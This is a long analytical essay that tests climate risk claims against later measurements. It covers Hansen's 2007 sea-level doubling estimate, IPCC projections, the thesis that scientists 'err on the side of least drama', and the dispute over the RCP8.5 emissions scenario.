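The board made its boldest comparison in 2020, when it declared the international security situation more dangerous than ever, "even at the height of the Cold War", which includes the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The board could reasonably argue that all the threats it now considers are together more dangerous than nuclear weapons alone used to be. But it estimated neither danger, and it had never moved the clock to reflect the Cuban crisis, so the clock's earlier settings could not support the comparison.

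## James Hansen and sea level rise

Sea level projections can be checked against measurements, unlike settings of the Doomsday Clock, which no event can prove wrong. Scientists were already making such projections when satellites began measuring sea level in the early 1990s. In 2007, James Hansen accused his fellow scientists of understating how far the sea might rise. The IPCC had just projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm for this century, while Hansen expected several meters if emissions kept growing. Almost twenty years of measurements since then allow a first check of both projections.

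### Why Hansen thought scientists were holding back

Hansen thought of the phrase "scientific reticence" when a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him. In his 2007 paper, he tried to explain why scientists who seemed deeply worried in private would not say so in public.

Part of his explanation was what he called the "John Mercer effect". Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University, warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate and raise the sea by several meters. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. He also thought scientists who preached caution got research money more easily.

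At least one writer has made Mercer's warning sound more extreme than it was. Climate Code Red (2017), a climate blog, quotes Mercer as writing that "a rapid deglaciation of West Antarctica" might be in progress "within about 50 years". In *When it's right to be reticent* (2007), the science writer Philip Ball described the warning as a possible sea level rise of over 5 meters within 50 years. Mercer had allowed about a century for most of the ice to disappear once the collapse was under way.

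Hansen's other evidence about money was his own loss of funding from the Department of Energy. In *Scientific Reticence* (2017), he put the loss at $230,000 a year and said that the department's managers had cited criticism of his 1981 paper by Michael MacCracken, the Livermore scientist who later took nuclear winter seriously. Another critic of the paper, S. I. Rasool, suspected that "some of us feel compelled to emphasize the worst case" to impress the officials who control funding. If Hansen was trying to do that, he did not succeed. But the managers may simply have found MacCracken's scientific objections convincing.

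Hansen also thought that journals more readily accept papers that "do not push too far and are larded with caveats". He suggested that scientists, like other people, care more about immediate consequences than delayed ones, so they worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns". A false alarm can embarrass them soon, while the harm from staying silent may come decades later.

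Hansen admitted that he "could not see how to prove" that glaciologists were being reticent, and conceded the point to the car manufacturers. Their silence could also have meant that they disagreed with him. He was relying on private conversations, e-mails and remarks such as one by a field glaciologist, who pointed to a shaft draining meltwater in Greenland and said that "the whole damned ice sheet" was going to go down it. That remark assumed that emissions would keep growing unchecked.

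Ball defended the cautious scientists. In the late 1980s, most of Hansen's colleagues thought it was too early to say that greenhouse warming had arrived. Hansen turned out to be right, but Ball argued that Hansen could just as easily have been wrong, because the evidence was not yet strong enough. Ball thought scientists should be free to voice their intuitions as individuals, but not as spokespeople for their field.

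In "Scientific reticence and sea level rise", Hansen wrote that "reticence is fine for the IPCC", but he asked the National Academy of Sciences for a separate report in plain language. Ball, who had read an early version of the paper, thought this meant speaking without the usual caveats, but the published version calls for "appropriate caveats".

### How an ice sheet can lose ice quickly

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers carry ice into the sea. Scientists can calculate surface melting reasonably well, but the speed of the glaciers is harder to predict because many end in floating ice shelves that hold back the ice behind them. If warm seawater thins a shelf or the shelf breaks up, the glaciers behind it speed up. After the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed in 2002, the glaciers that had fed it accelerated far inland.

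West Antarctica is especially vulnerable because its ice rests on bedrock well below sea level. According to Brysse and colleagues, its disintegration would raise sea level by 3–6 meters over a few centuries to a few millennia. Hansen expected the process to speed itself up because wet ice is darker than snow and absorbs more sunlight, meltwater runs down to the base of the ice and lubricates it, and the surface reaches warmer air as it sinks.

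He also pointed out that the Earth was already absorbing more heat than it gave off. If all the excess heat went into melting ice, the sea would rise by about a meter per decade. There was therefore enough heat for a rapid rise, but most of it was going into the ocean, and the calculation does not cover how quickly that heat would reach the ice.

Past climates provide better evidence about how much ice a warmer world can eventually lose. Three million years ago, according to Hansen, the world was only 2–3 °C warmer than today and the sea was 15–35 meters higher. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) describes a more recent warm period, between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, when the Earth was 0.5–1.5 °C warmer than before industrialization and the sea was probably several meters higher than now. The ice may have taken many centuries to melt, though, so these comparisons do not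 establish how much the sea will rise by 2100.

### What the IPCC left out in 2007

By the time the IPCC wrote its 2007 report, parts of West Antarctica were changing much faster than the ice sheet models had predicted. As Brysse and colleagues describe it, the authors had at least four options:

- use the existing models and explain their flaws
- make several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was
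- present their figures as a probable lower bound
- calculate what they could and leave out any future acceleration of the ice

They chose the last option. Their range covered the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers and ice sheet surfaces. They added a small amount for the glaciers' flow, assuming it would stay roughly constant, and said openly that they had left out rapid changes.

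Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, said that many people had wanted the authors to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in". He thought they did not know enough to give an answer. Several authors later told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgment they could make with the information they had. Research on rough estimates was just emerging and had not yet passed peer review. Soon after the report came out, news that a Greenland glacier had slowed again seemed to support their caution. Hansen replied that treating one glacier as proof was like citing a cold snap against global warming.

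Hans von Storch, a climate scientist at a German coastal research institute, argued more generally for waiting. "The newest results are not necessarily the best ones," he told *Science* in June 2007, as quoted in Inkstain's *Scientists, the Public and Risk* (2007). He thought the IPCC should act as "a certain filter" between new findings and the public. Surprising findings often turn out to be wrong, and a report that followed each one would have to keep changing its conclusions.

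But the filter worked badly here because the IPCC still published a total, and leaving the acceleration out of a total has the same effect as estimating it at zero. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) gives the top of the IPCC's range for 2100 as 110 cm in the 1990 report, 94 cm in 1996 and 88 cm in 2001. These reports used different emissions scenarios and methods, so the ranges are not strictly comparable. Still, a reader who saw the figure drop to 59 cm in 2007 would naturally think the danger had shrunk, and *Science* reported that many news stories gave this impression.

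Observations had already shown that the ice could speed up, so the headline range understated the risk, although the text around it was accurate. Calling the figures a probable lower bound would have required no new research and prevented much of the misunderstanding.

Hansen's idea of reticence does not explain this decision well. Alley thought nobody could give a reliable number, so he was not hiding a larger one that he privately believed. In *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer found that the IPCC's authors had become less certain about West Antarctica partly because of new information, but also because of how the IPCC chose them and how the writing groups worked together. A committee can produce a figure that is too low even if all its members say what they think.

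### Hansen's doubling calculation

Hansen gave an estimate of sea level rise, with a warning about how he had arrived at it. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double each decade until most of West Antarctica's ice had gone.

| Decade | Added by ice sheets if the amount doubles | Running total | Approximate measured amount |
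|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–15 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 2015–25 | 2 cm | 3 cm | 1 cm |
| 2025–35 | 4 cm | 7 cm | |
| 2035–45 | 8 cm | 15 cm | |
| 2045–55 | 16 cm | 31 cm | |
| 2055–65 | 32 cm | 63 cm | |
| 2065–75 | 64 cm | 127 cm | |
| 2075–85 | 128 cm | 255 cm | |
| 2085–95 | 256 cm | 511 cm | |

Half of the rise comes in the last decade, so the total depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead of every 10, the total by 2095 would be about 52 cm, and with a doubling time of 40 years it would be about 20 cm. Even a 2-meter rise would require the rate to double about every 12 years.

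Hansen wrote that he could not prove that his ten-year doubling time for ice loss was right, but he was confident that it gave a far better estimate than steady growth would. He also called a multi-meter rise on the scale of a century "a near certainty" if emissions kept growing, and told *Science*, "I just can't imagine that you could keep sea-level rise under a meter." He had only a few years of satellite data showing that ice losses had at least doubled. The data were good evidence of a serious danger, but not of a near certainty. Hansen therefore overstated the risk relative to the evidence, though there is no reason to doubt that he believed what he said.

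The latest measurements, covering 2002 to 2025, come from Isabella Velicogna's conference abstract *Antarctica Ice Mass Loss Since 2002 From Satellite Time Variable Gravity Missions*. Velicogna co-authored a later paper with Hansen about rapid ice loss, so she is unlikely to be biased against his view. She reports that Greenland lost an average of 251 billion tonnes of ice a year and Antarctica 101 billion, both with "negligible acceleration". About 360 billion tonnes of ice raise the sea by 1 mm, so the two ice sheets raised it by roughly 1 mm a year, or 1 cm per decade.

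Hansen's illustration was therefore about right for the first decade, but its 2 cm for the second was about twice the actual rise. The uncertainty is large, especially for Antarctica, but even with the combined margins of error for the two ice sheets, the average is below about 1.3 mm a year. Hansen's illustration required an average of 1.5 mm a year from 2005 to 2025. Physics World's *NASA satellite missions track 16 years of Earth's melting ice sheets* describes separate laser measurements for 2003–2019 that imply about 0.9 mm a year.

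Hansen can reply in part with his 2017 argument that heavy snowfall can hide glacier losses and that the speed at which ice reaches the sea is a better guide to the future. Greenland's losses have slowed since 2012 because of a run of colder summers, and extra snow did halt Antarctica's overall loss from 2019 to 2024. Meanwhile, the fast-flowing glaciers along West Antarctica's Amundsen Sea coast lost 124 billion tonnes a year, more than Antarctica as a whole.

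However, snow that stays on Antarctica keeps water out of the sea, and Hansen's 2007 illustration was about how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. In 2017 he predicted that Antarctica's ice losses would start growing again in the next several years, but they paused shortly afterward.

Hansen was right that ice loss had grown quickly before he wrote. Meteorological Technology International reports that ice sheet melting has increased fivefold since the early 1990s, and that its share of sea level rise has grown from 5.6% to 25.6%. If the gravity measurements are also right, most of the increase in melting came in the 1990s and 2000s. Hansen seems to have mistaken a temporary acceleration for a lasting trend.

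Mercer's 50 years end in 2028. Judging by the Amundsen Sea figures, West Antarctica may be deglaciating, but not yet rapidly. Its glaciers have sped up much as he feared, and their retreat may already be hard to stop. But losing 124 billion tonnes of ice a year raises sea level by only about a third of a millimeter annually. At that rate, the sea would take nearly 9,000 years to rise 3 meters.

### How the IPCC's projections have fared

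The IPCC's projections of total sea level rise have been fairly accurate, partly because some of the errors canceled out. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf of Tulane University reviewed the IPCC's 1996 report, which projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. The sea rose by about 9 cm, according to Tulane's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the report must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 cm.

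The 2001 report did worse, projecting a rise of less than 2 mm a year. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison which found that the sea had risen 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, though that period is short and began before the report came out. But they also cite Roger Pielke Jr., who found in 2008 that the median projection in the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had been too high.

The 2013 report was slightly too high as well. It projected that sea level would rise about 4.0 mm a year from 2007 to 2022, and satellites measured about 3.7 mm. It also overestimated how much water melting ice and other sources on land would add to the sea, the opposite of the 1996 error.

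These four comparisons include two underestimates and two overestimates. They suggest that the IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise when it knew little about how warm seawater melts them, but not that it has kept doing so.

### Extreme ice loss after 2007

The IPCC has since shown this danger separately from its main projection. A chart in its sixth assessment, completed in 2023, gives likely ranges of sea level rise for different emissions scenarios and adds a dashed line for ice sheet processes that are unlikely but would have severe effects. The IPCC warned that a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

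This is much better than the 2007 treatment, because a coastal planner can see both the central estimate and the tail. The dashed line is still hard to interpret. It marks the 83rd percentile of a set of projections in which the IPCC has low confidence, so it doesn't mean there is a 17% chance of a higher rise.

Some researchers want the IPCC to keep showing such extremes in its next assessment. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarizes a study in a Royal Society journal warning that ice sheet models omit some processes and may underestimate future rise. The study concludes that planning for at least 1 meter of rise this century may be necessary. By the cost-loss rule, that can be sensible advice for a city building a sea wall even if the most likely rise is smaller.

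In 2016 Hansen and 18 colleagues published a paper known as *Ice Melt*, which concluded that continued high emissions could raise the sea by several meters within 50 to 150 years. It considered doubling times for ice loss of 10, 20 and 40 years, not just one. The word "could" and the wider range of dates improved on the "near certainty" of 2007, but the conclusion still depended on ice loss doubling about every 10 to 20 years.

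In *Scientific Reticence*, Hansen recounts that a leading science reporter asked six experts about his paper on sea level rise, and five advised against covering it. One scientist dismissed the paper because it assumed unrealistically large flows of meltwater into the ocean. Hansen answered that the flows started from observed amounts and became very large only after many doublings, and that some of his conclusions did not depend on those later amounts. Other critics complained that he had put "superstorms" in the title to attract attention.

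In 2016 the experts doubted Hansen in private as well as in public, whereas in the late 1980s, by his account, some scientists had agreed with him in private but would not say so publicly. Hansen was "not convinced" that reticence was the whole explanation, since it seemed unlikely that recognized experts were ignoring much of the evidence. This is a significant concession, because it means they may have considered his evidence and found it weak.

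In 2025 Hansen and his colleagues warned that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, could collapse within 20 to 30 years. The Daily Climate's *Polar ice melt may collapse key ocean current by 2050, scientists warn* notes that the warning contradicts the IPCC's assessments. Hansen thinks a shutdown would change how the ocean melts the ice sheets and therefore how fast the sea rises.

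The same 2025 study found that the rate of global warming had increased by 50% since 2010, and independent estimates give this some support. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming at 0.27 °C per decade over 2016–2025, about 40% higher than the 0.19 °C per decade that Brysse and colleagues cite for the 25 years up to 2009. But faster warming does not by itself show that the circulation will collapse by 2055.

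Hansen now criticizes the IPCC more sharply than he did in 2007. In *Runaway Climate* (2026), he writes that the danger of passing a "point of no return", after which ice sheet collapse is unavoidable, is "taboo" with the IPCC. That is hard to reconcile with the dashed line on the IPCC's own chart, although he could fairly say that a line ending in 2100 does not show what will become unavoidable later. In the same chapter, he admits that he was wrong in his 2009 book to infer runaway warming from a climate model that had broken down under extreme conditions.

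### Who is ahead, and why 2100 remains open

So far, ice loss has been closer to the IPCC's assumption of steady flow than to Hansen's doubling. Hansen made his prediction conditional on growing emissions, but this does not explain the shortfall, because Forster et al. report that greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes a year over 2015–2024. They also see signs that carbon dioxide emissions are growing more slowly. If emissions fall substantially, the later part of Hansen's prediction may never be fairly tested.

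The IPCC's 2007 range also looks doubtful. Tulane University cites a NASA finding that the rate of sea level rise doubled over about 30 years. The sea rose 9 cm in that time, so the rate must have gone from roughly 2 mm to 4 mm a year. If the rate keeps increasing by the same amount each year, the sea will rise by about 60 cm between 1993 and 2100. That is around the top of the 2007 range, even without any collapse of the ice sheets, but far below the several meters Hansen expected.

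The first two decades are a weak test of what happens by 2100, because they account for only 3 of the 511 cm in Hansen's illustration. Each decade of delay in the doubling cuts the total by about half. If the ice sheets keep adding 1 cm per decade until 2035 and the amount then starts to double each decade, they will have added 129 cm by 2095, and Hansen's more modest claim of a rise above 1 meter will be correct. The satellite record shows no sign that the doubling is about to begin, but it is too short to rule that out.

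## The claim that climate scientists err on the side of least drama

James Hansen relied mainly on private conversations when he argued that his colleagues were holding back. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues, a team of two historians of science, a social scientist and a climate scientist, looked for the same tendency across climate research. They argued that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

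Hansen had suggested that scientists keep quiet because they don't want to say something that proves slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because people who simply fear being wrong should err in both directions. In the cases Brysse and colleagues reviewed, climate scientists had often predicted too little change and rarely too much. They concluded that scientists particularly want to avoid "the wrong of over-prediction".

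The thesis is true only if predictions have turned out too mild more often than too severe, and if scientists' dislike of drama is part of the reason. Predictions could also be too mild for other reasons, such as ignorance of how ice behaves.

### The evidence that predictions were too mild

Brysse and colleagues drew mostly on reviews published between 2007 and 2009. In the first, Stefan Rahmstorf and six colleagues, including Hansen, compared the IPCC's 2001 projections with measurements. The world had warmed by 0.33 °C in the 16 years since 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. Roger Pielke Jr. found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had predicted too much warming, and that the next three, taken together, were about right. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 update by an international group of scientists, also found that temperatures matched the models. These reviews show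 that the IPCC was not alarmist about temperature, but not that it regularly predicted too little warming.

The case is stronger for Arctic sea ice. In the summer of 2007 the ice shrank well below the worst case in the IPCC's models, and in 2012 it set another record low, which still stands. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the 2026 minimum only tied for tenth lowest since satellite measurements began. The models did underestimate the loss up to 2012, but some of that loss may have been a temporary swing.

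Permafrost, or frozen ground, holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. It can release greenhouse gases as it thaws, but none of the IPCC's projections up to 2007 included these emissions. Leaving them out made the projections too low, though Brysse and colleagues did not estimate by how much. The size of the error depends on how much of the carbon escapes and how soon. Omissions can also make projections too high. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg suggests that the 1990 projections showed too much warming partly because they ignored aerosols, airborne particles that cool the climate.

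The IPCC's assessment of hurricanes neither supports nor refutes the thesis. In 2007, the IPCC judged that intense storms had probably increased in some regions and that humans had more likely than not contributed. In 2010, ten experts with a wide range of views reached slightly weaker conclusions than the IPCC had.

Brysse and colleagues also noted that carbon dioxide emissions had followed the IPCC's highest scenarios, though they mentioned the objection that the scenarios were not meant as short-term forecasts. Emissions depend on economic growth and government policy, so underestimating them doesn't show that scientists play down physical dangers. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, covered a longer period and found that most older projections had instead assumed too much carbon dioxide in the air, with concentrations growing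 up to twice as fast as they did.

The reviews are also less independent than they look. Brysse and colleagues described the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* as an independent analysis by a different group, but Rahmstorf co-wrote it, and they acknowledged that its data overlapped substantially with his.

Naomi Oreskes, one of the four who proposed the thesis, gave a newer example in *Why Scientists Got the Fast Pace of Arctic Warming Wrong*, published in Scientific American. The Arctic has warmed nearly four times as fast as the whole Earth since 1979, and few models had predicted such a large difference. In one well-regarded set of simulations, no run warmed the Arctic as much as the measurements show. Oreskes acknowledged that sparse measurements or differing definitions of the Arctic might explain some of the gap, but she suspected that scientists who fear accusations of hype subconsciously bias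 their models. Such a bias ought to appear in the global average temperature too, since skeptics attack that number most.

### Seventeen temperature projections

Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures observed afterward, up to 2017 at the latest.

A temperature projection can be wrong because the model has bad physics or because the modelers misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, the researchers also compared warming with forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square meter. They divided the warming by the increase in forcing and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the world warms 0.5 °C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square meter, the result is 1.85 °C per doubling. A model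 with good physics should match the real world on this measure even if its assumed emissions were wrong.

| Comparison | Consistent with observations | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming relative to forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the projections come from Hansen's 1988 paper, which featured in his testimony to Congress. Two were too warm, and the third, which assumed drastic limits on emissions, was not warm enough. The middle scenario, which he had called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed roughly 20% too much for a given amount of forcing, a difference within the margin of error.

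The IPCC's 1990 report predicted 0.3 °C of warming per decade under "business as usual", with a range of 0.2 to 0.5 °C. The world warmed by about 0.19 °C per decade in the 25 years up to 2009. Forcing rose 55% faster in the IPCC's projection than in reality, which accounts for most of the difference. The projection is still not among the four in the table that were too warm, because a projection counts as consistent whenever the margin of error for the difference includes zero, which is more likely when the margin is wide.

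Some of the successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere would warm instantly, without the ocean slowing it down, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The two errors roughly canceled. The 17 projections are also not all independent, since five come from two of Hansen's papers.

With those reservations, the comparison is the best evidence on central estimates of warming, and it shows no consistent bias in either direction. In Science Feedback, Berg and other scientists made the same point against a 2019 *New York Times* op-ed headlined "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong". Berg thought that warming had kept pace with projections, but that polar ice had melted faster than expected because early researchers knew so little about it that they made cautious predictions.

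### The record warmth since 2023

The comparison stopped in 2017, before a run of exceptionally hot years. In ERA5, a European temperature dataset, November 2026 was 2.05 °C warmer than the late 19th century, the first month to reach 2 °C of warming. According to the Associated Press's *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* (2026), many climate models had projected such warmth only seven or eight years later.

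The models are not necessarily seven or eight years behind, because a strong El Niño could push a single month that far ahead of a model whose long-term trend was correct. El Niño is a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily heats the whole planet, and November fell during what is probably the strongest on record. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, calculates that the month was 0.59 °C above the long-term trend, and that the peak months of earlier strong El Niños were 0.35–0.45 °C above it. Seven or eight years of warming at the current rate of 0.34 °C per decade comes to about 0.25 °C.

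The trend is better evidence of underestimation. The rate of 0.34 °C per decade is about twice the rate from 1970 to 2000, although it comes from a curve that ends in an unusually hot year. The average rate over the past 30 years is 0.28 °C per decade. El Niño mainly moves heat from the ocean into the air, so it doesn't easily explain why the planet is absorbing more heat. In *State of the climate*, Hausfather puts the Earth's energy imbalance at about 1.25 watts per square meter over the past decade, compared with 0.5 in the 2000s. Scientists have also had trouble fully explaining the heat of 2023, which arrived well before that year's El Niño peaked.

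Recent projections may therefore prove somewhat low. But the IPCC's 1990 figure of 0.3 °C per decade, which was too high for 25 years, is now close to the actual rate. A few more years of data could change which projections look cautious or alarmist.

### What scientists said in interviews

To find out about motives, Brysse and colleagues held open-ended interviews between 2008 and 2011 with scientists who studied the ozone layer or the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin made his remark about best guesses being worse than the IPCC's figures in one of these interviews. He thought scientific assessments followed a "crying wolf principle", because "if you cry wolf too often, then nobody believes you anymore".

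Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to the IPCC's second and third reports, thought both gave too little emphasis to "the more extreme possibilities". He partly blamed the treatment of Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. Harris said the fossil fuel industry had "absolutely vilified" Santer and that this had made others more careful.

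These interviews are rare direct evidence of what scientists believe but leave out. Shanklin's remark matters most because it concerns scientists' best guesses and not only the extremes. But he was best known for his ozone research, and he may have been passing on what colleagues had told him. The interviews were not a survey, so we can't tell from them how many IPCC authors would have agreed with either man.

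### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

A 1992 warning from NASA shows what can happen to scientists who raise a false alarm. That January, aircraft over the Arctic measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that destroys ozone. On February 3, NASA scientists announced that an ozone hole like Antarctica's could open over the Arctic that spring.

Chlorine destroys ozone quickly only when sunlight returns while the air is still cold enough for certain clouds to form, because key reactions take place on the cloud particles. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the clouds did not form and no hole opened.

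The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to serve an environmental agenda and called the announcement "the cry of the apocalyptic". The *Wall Street Journal* reported another blow to NASA's credibility. Even a scientist at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, implied that the announcement was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

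The scientists had not overstated the risk, because the measurements supported their statement that an ozone hole could form over the Arctic. In the winter of 2010–11, after a long spell of extreme cold, the Arctic developed an ozone hole comparable to those seen in some years over Antarctica.

Brysse and colleagues use the 1992 episode to show that critics attack scientists for predicting too much damage. They knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too undramatic, though the 2019 *New York Times* op-ed made roughly that criticism. The 1992 warning is also an awkward example of scientific restraint, since NASA went to the press within weeks of taking the measurements. It is better evidence of how scientists learn to be cautious than of how cautious they already were.

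### Restraint, reputation and outside attack

Brysse and colleagues think the main cause is the values of science itself. Scientists admire objectivity and self-control and distrust emotion, so a conclusion that frightens people can seem unscientific. They also depend on their reputations among their peers, who may think less of someone who makes dramatic claims. The pressure could be worse for women, whom colleagues may more readily dismiss as emotional, although Brysse and colleagues raise this only as a question for later research.

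They use the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that politics is not the only cause. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, but geologists had preferred gradual explanations since the 19th century. One paleontologist described his colleagues as following a "principle of minimum astonishment". The example shows that scientists can resist a dramatic idea without outside pressure, but it concerns the distant past and not a danger to the public.

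Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, put more weight on outside attack, which they argue can bias even scientists who are trying to be fair. Industry groups challenge alarming results and leave reassuring ones alone, so the alarming results face much tougher checking. Scientists who want to be fair to their critics may then accept the reassuring results too easily. Something similar had happened with logging on US public lands, where the timber industry attacked research that called for less cutting. The accepted estimate of sustainable logging ended up more than twice as high as later research could support.

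If climate scientists err on the side of least drama, new findings should usually turn out worse than the consensus. Freudenburg and Muselli tested this on 137 articles about new climate research in four large American newspapers, from 1998–2002 and 2008. Of these, 117 reported findings that were worse than scientists had thought, 15 reported findings that were about as expected, and 5 reported findings that were better.

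The ratio is striking, but it may partly reflect editors' preference for bad news. Freudenburg and Muselli reply that they chose these newspapers because earlier research had found them biased toward presenting climate science as disputed. But they also explain that science reporters usually cover new findings and quote other scientists, while the political critics appear mostly in policy stories. The bias that was supposed to make the test hard may therefore be weak in these articles.

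The 117 articles are also hard to reconcile with a general dislike of drama, because researchers had published those alarming findings. They fit better with the idea that scientists become more cautious later, when a panel has to agree on a summary.

### How a panel loses the worst cases

Several of the same researchers later studied such panels for a book, *Discerning Experts*, and summarized it in a Scientific American article, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. They found no fraud and little reason to doubt the panels' results overall. But panel members felt they had to speak with one voice, partly because they feared governments would treat any disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

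Suppose most members of a panel think the answer to a question lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so the panel reports that range and leaves out the 100. If nine of ten members expect 5 and one expects 100, the average of their estimates is 14.5, which is above the published range.

The panel's reported range is too low because its members disagree about the high end and the panel reports only what everyone accepts. This can happen even if no member dislikes drama. If a few members had instead thought the answer might be as low as 0.01, the same rule would have excluded that reassuring possibility. Many climate risks have a longer tail on the dangerous side, so a panel that follows this rule will tend to understate them.

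The researchers think reputation adds to the effect. Many scientists told themselves that a low estimate was the "conservative" one, although a low estimate of an approaching hurricane would not be conservative for the people in its path. Some panel members also preferred to give no estimate when the data conflicted, as the IPCC did in 2007 for the accelerating flow of ice into the sea. Incentives differ outside panels, where academics can win attention by disagreeing with prominent colleagues.

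### Predictions that went too far

In 2007 the IPCC also made a well-known error that overstated the danger. In its volume on the impacts of climate change, it said the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 was very high if the world kept warming at its current rate. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Many of these glaciers are far too thick to melt that quickly, and in January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret for the mistake.

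The claim overstated the risk by any reading of the evidence. It was one passage in a very long volume and did not appear in the summary for governments, so it is poor evidence that scientists generally exaggerate. But it limits how widely the least drama thesis applies. Brysse and colleagues concentrated on the IPCC's volumes on physical science, which have different authors from the volume on impacts, and the reviewers of the impacts volume did not stop every dramatic claim.

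Some individual scientists made bolder predictions about Arctic sea ice. In 2007 Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, projected that the ocean could be free of summer ice by 2013. Peter Wadhams of the University of Cambridge predicted in 2012 that this would happen in 2015 or 2016. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometers of ice remains, and even the record low of 2012 left more than 3 million. Both forecasts failed, apparently because Maslowski and Wadhams, much like Hansen in his doubling calculation, assumed that a few years of very fast loss would continue.

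Journalists sometimes went further still. In an article about Oreskes's argument that scientists understate the danger, Grist (2011) wrote that "the Arctic now has ice-free summers", which was false then and is still false.

### The dispute over the highest emissions scenario

A more widespread complaint concerns RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square meter in 2100. Thousands of studies have used it to calculate the effects of climate change. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that the scenario would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. They objected that researchers and journalists often called it "business as usual", though it was meant as an unlikely, high-risk future.

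A study of what would happen under RCP8.5 is a legitimate conditional projection. Calling the scenario "business as usual" presents it as a forecast, so readers will expect damage that is actually at the high end of the range. That overstates the risk even if every calculation in the study is correct. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario in 2020 by showing that its total emissions since 2005 were within about 1% of the real total. But the scenarios differ much less in their early decades than later in the century, so this match gives little support to the later coal boom that RCP8.5 assumes.

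The argument has since become political. In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, which US agencies use for planning. One reason it gave was that nobody expects emissions to be that high. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, replied that the assessment had never claimed otherwise. Dessler found 98 passages that used either name, of which 84 called the scenario very high, 6 called it high, 8 gave no description and none called it business as usual.

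Dessler also argued that the scenario's temperatures remain possible even if its emissions are not. He ran a simple climate model with 841 sets of assumptions about how the climate responds to emissions, all consistent with the warming so far. With medium emissions, 0.5% of the runs, or about four, ended the century hotter than the middle run for the highest emissions, which reached around 4 °C of warming.

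By this calculation, warming of 4 °C has roughly a 1-in-200 chance if emissions are medium, and a greater chance if they are higher. Such a hot world is still worth studying, because the cost-loss rule can justify preparing for much less likely dangers, and deleting the scenario would hide an unlikely but severe risk. But at those odds, it was misleading to present RCP8.5 as the expected future.

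Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, neither overstates nor understates the risk. He gives a central estimate of about 2.9 °C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, and adds that warming could still reach 4 °C if the climate or the carbon cycle responds more strongly than expected.

### The neglect of warming above 3 °C

Florian Jehn and colleagues found in *Betting on the best case* (2021) that scientists know less about very hot futures than the many studies using RCP8.5 would suggest. They compared how often IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming with how likely that level was. Warming of 3 °C or more received much less attention than its probability justified.

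Luke Kemp and colleagues built on this claim in *Climate Endgame* (2022), arguing that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes, including societal collapse and human extinction. They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had already given extreme scenarios too much attention, and that nobody should overstate catastrophic risks either.

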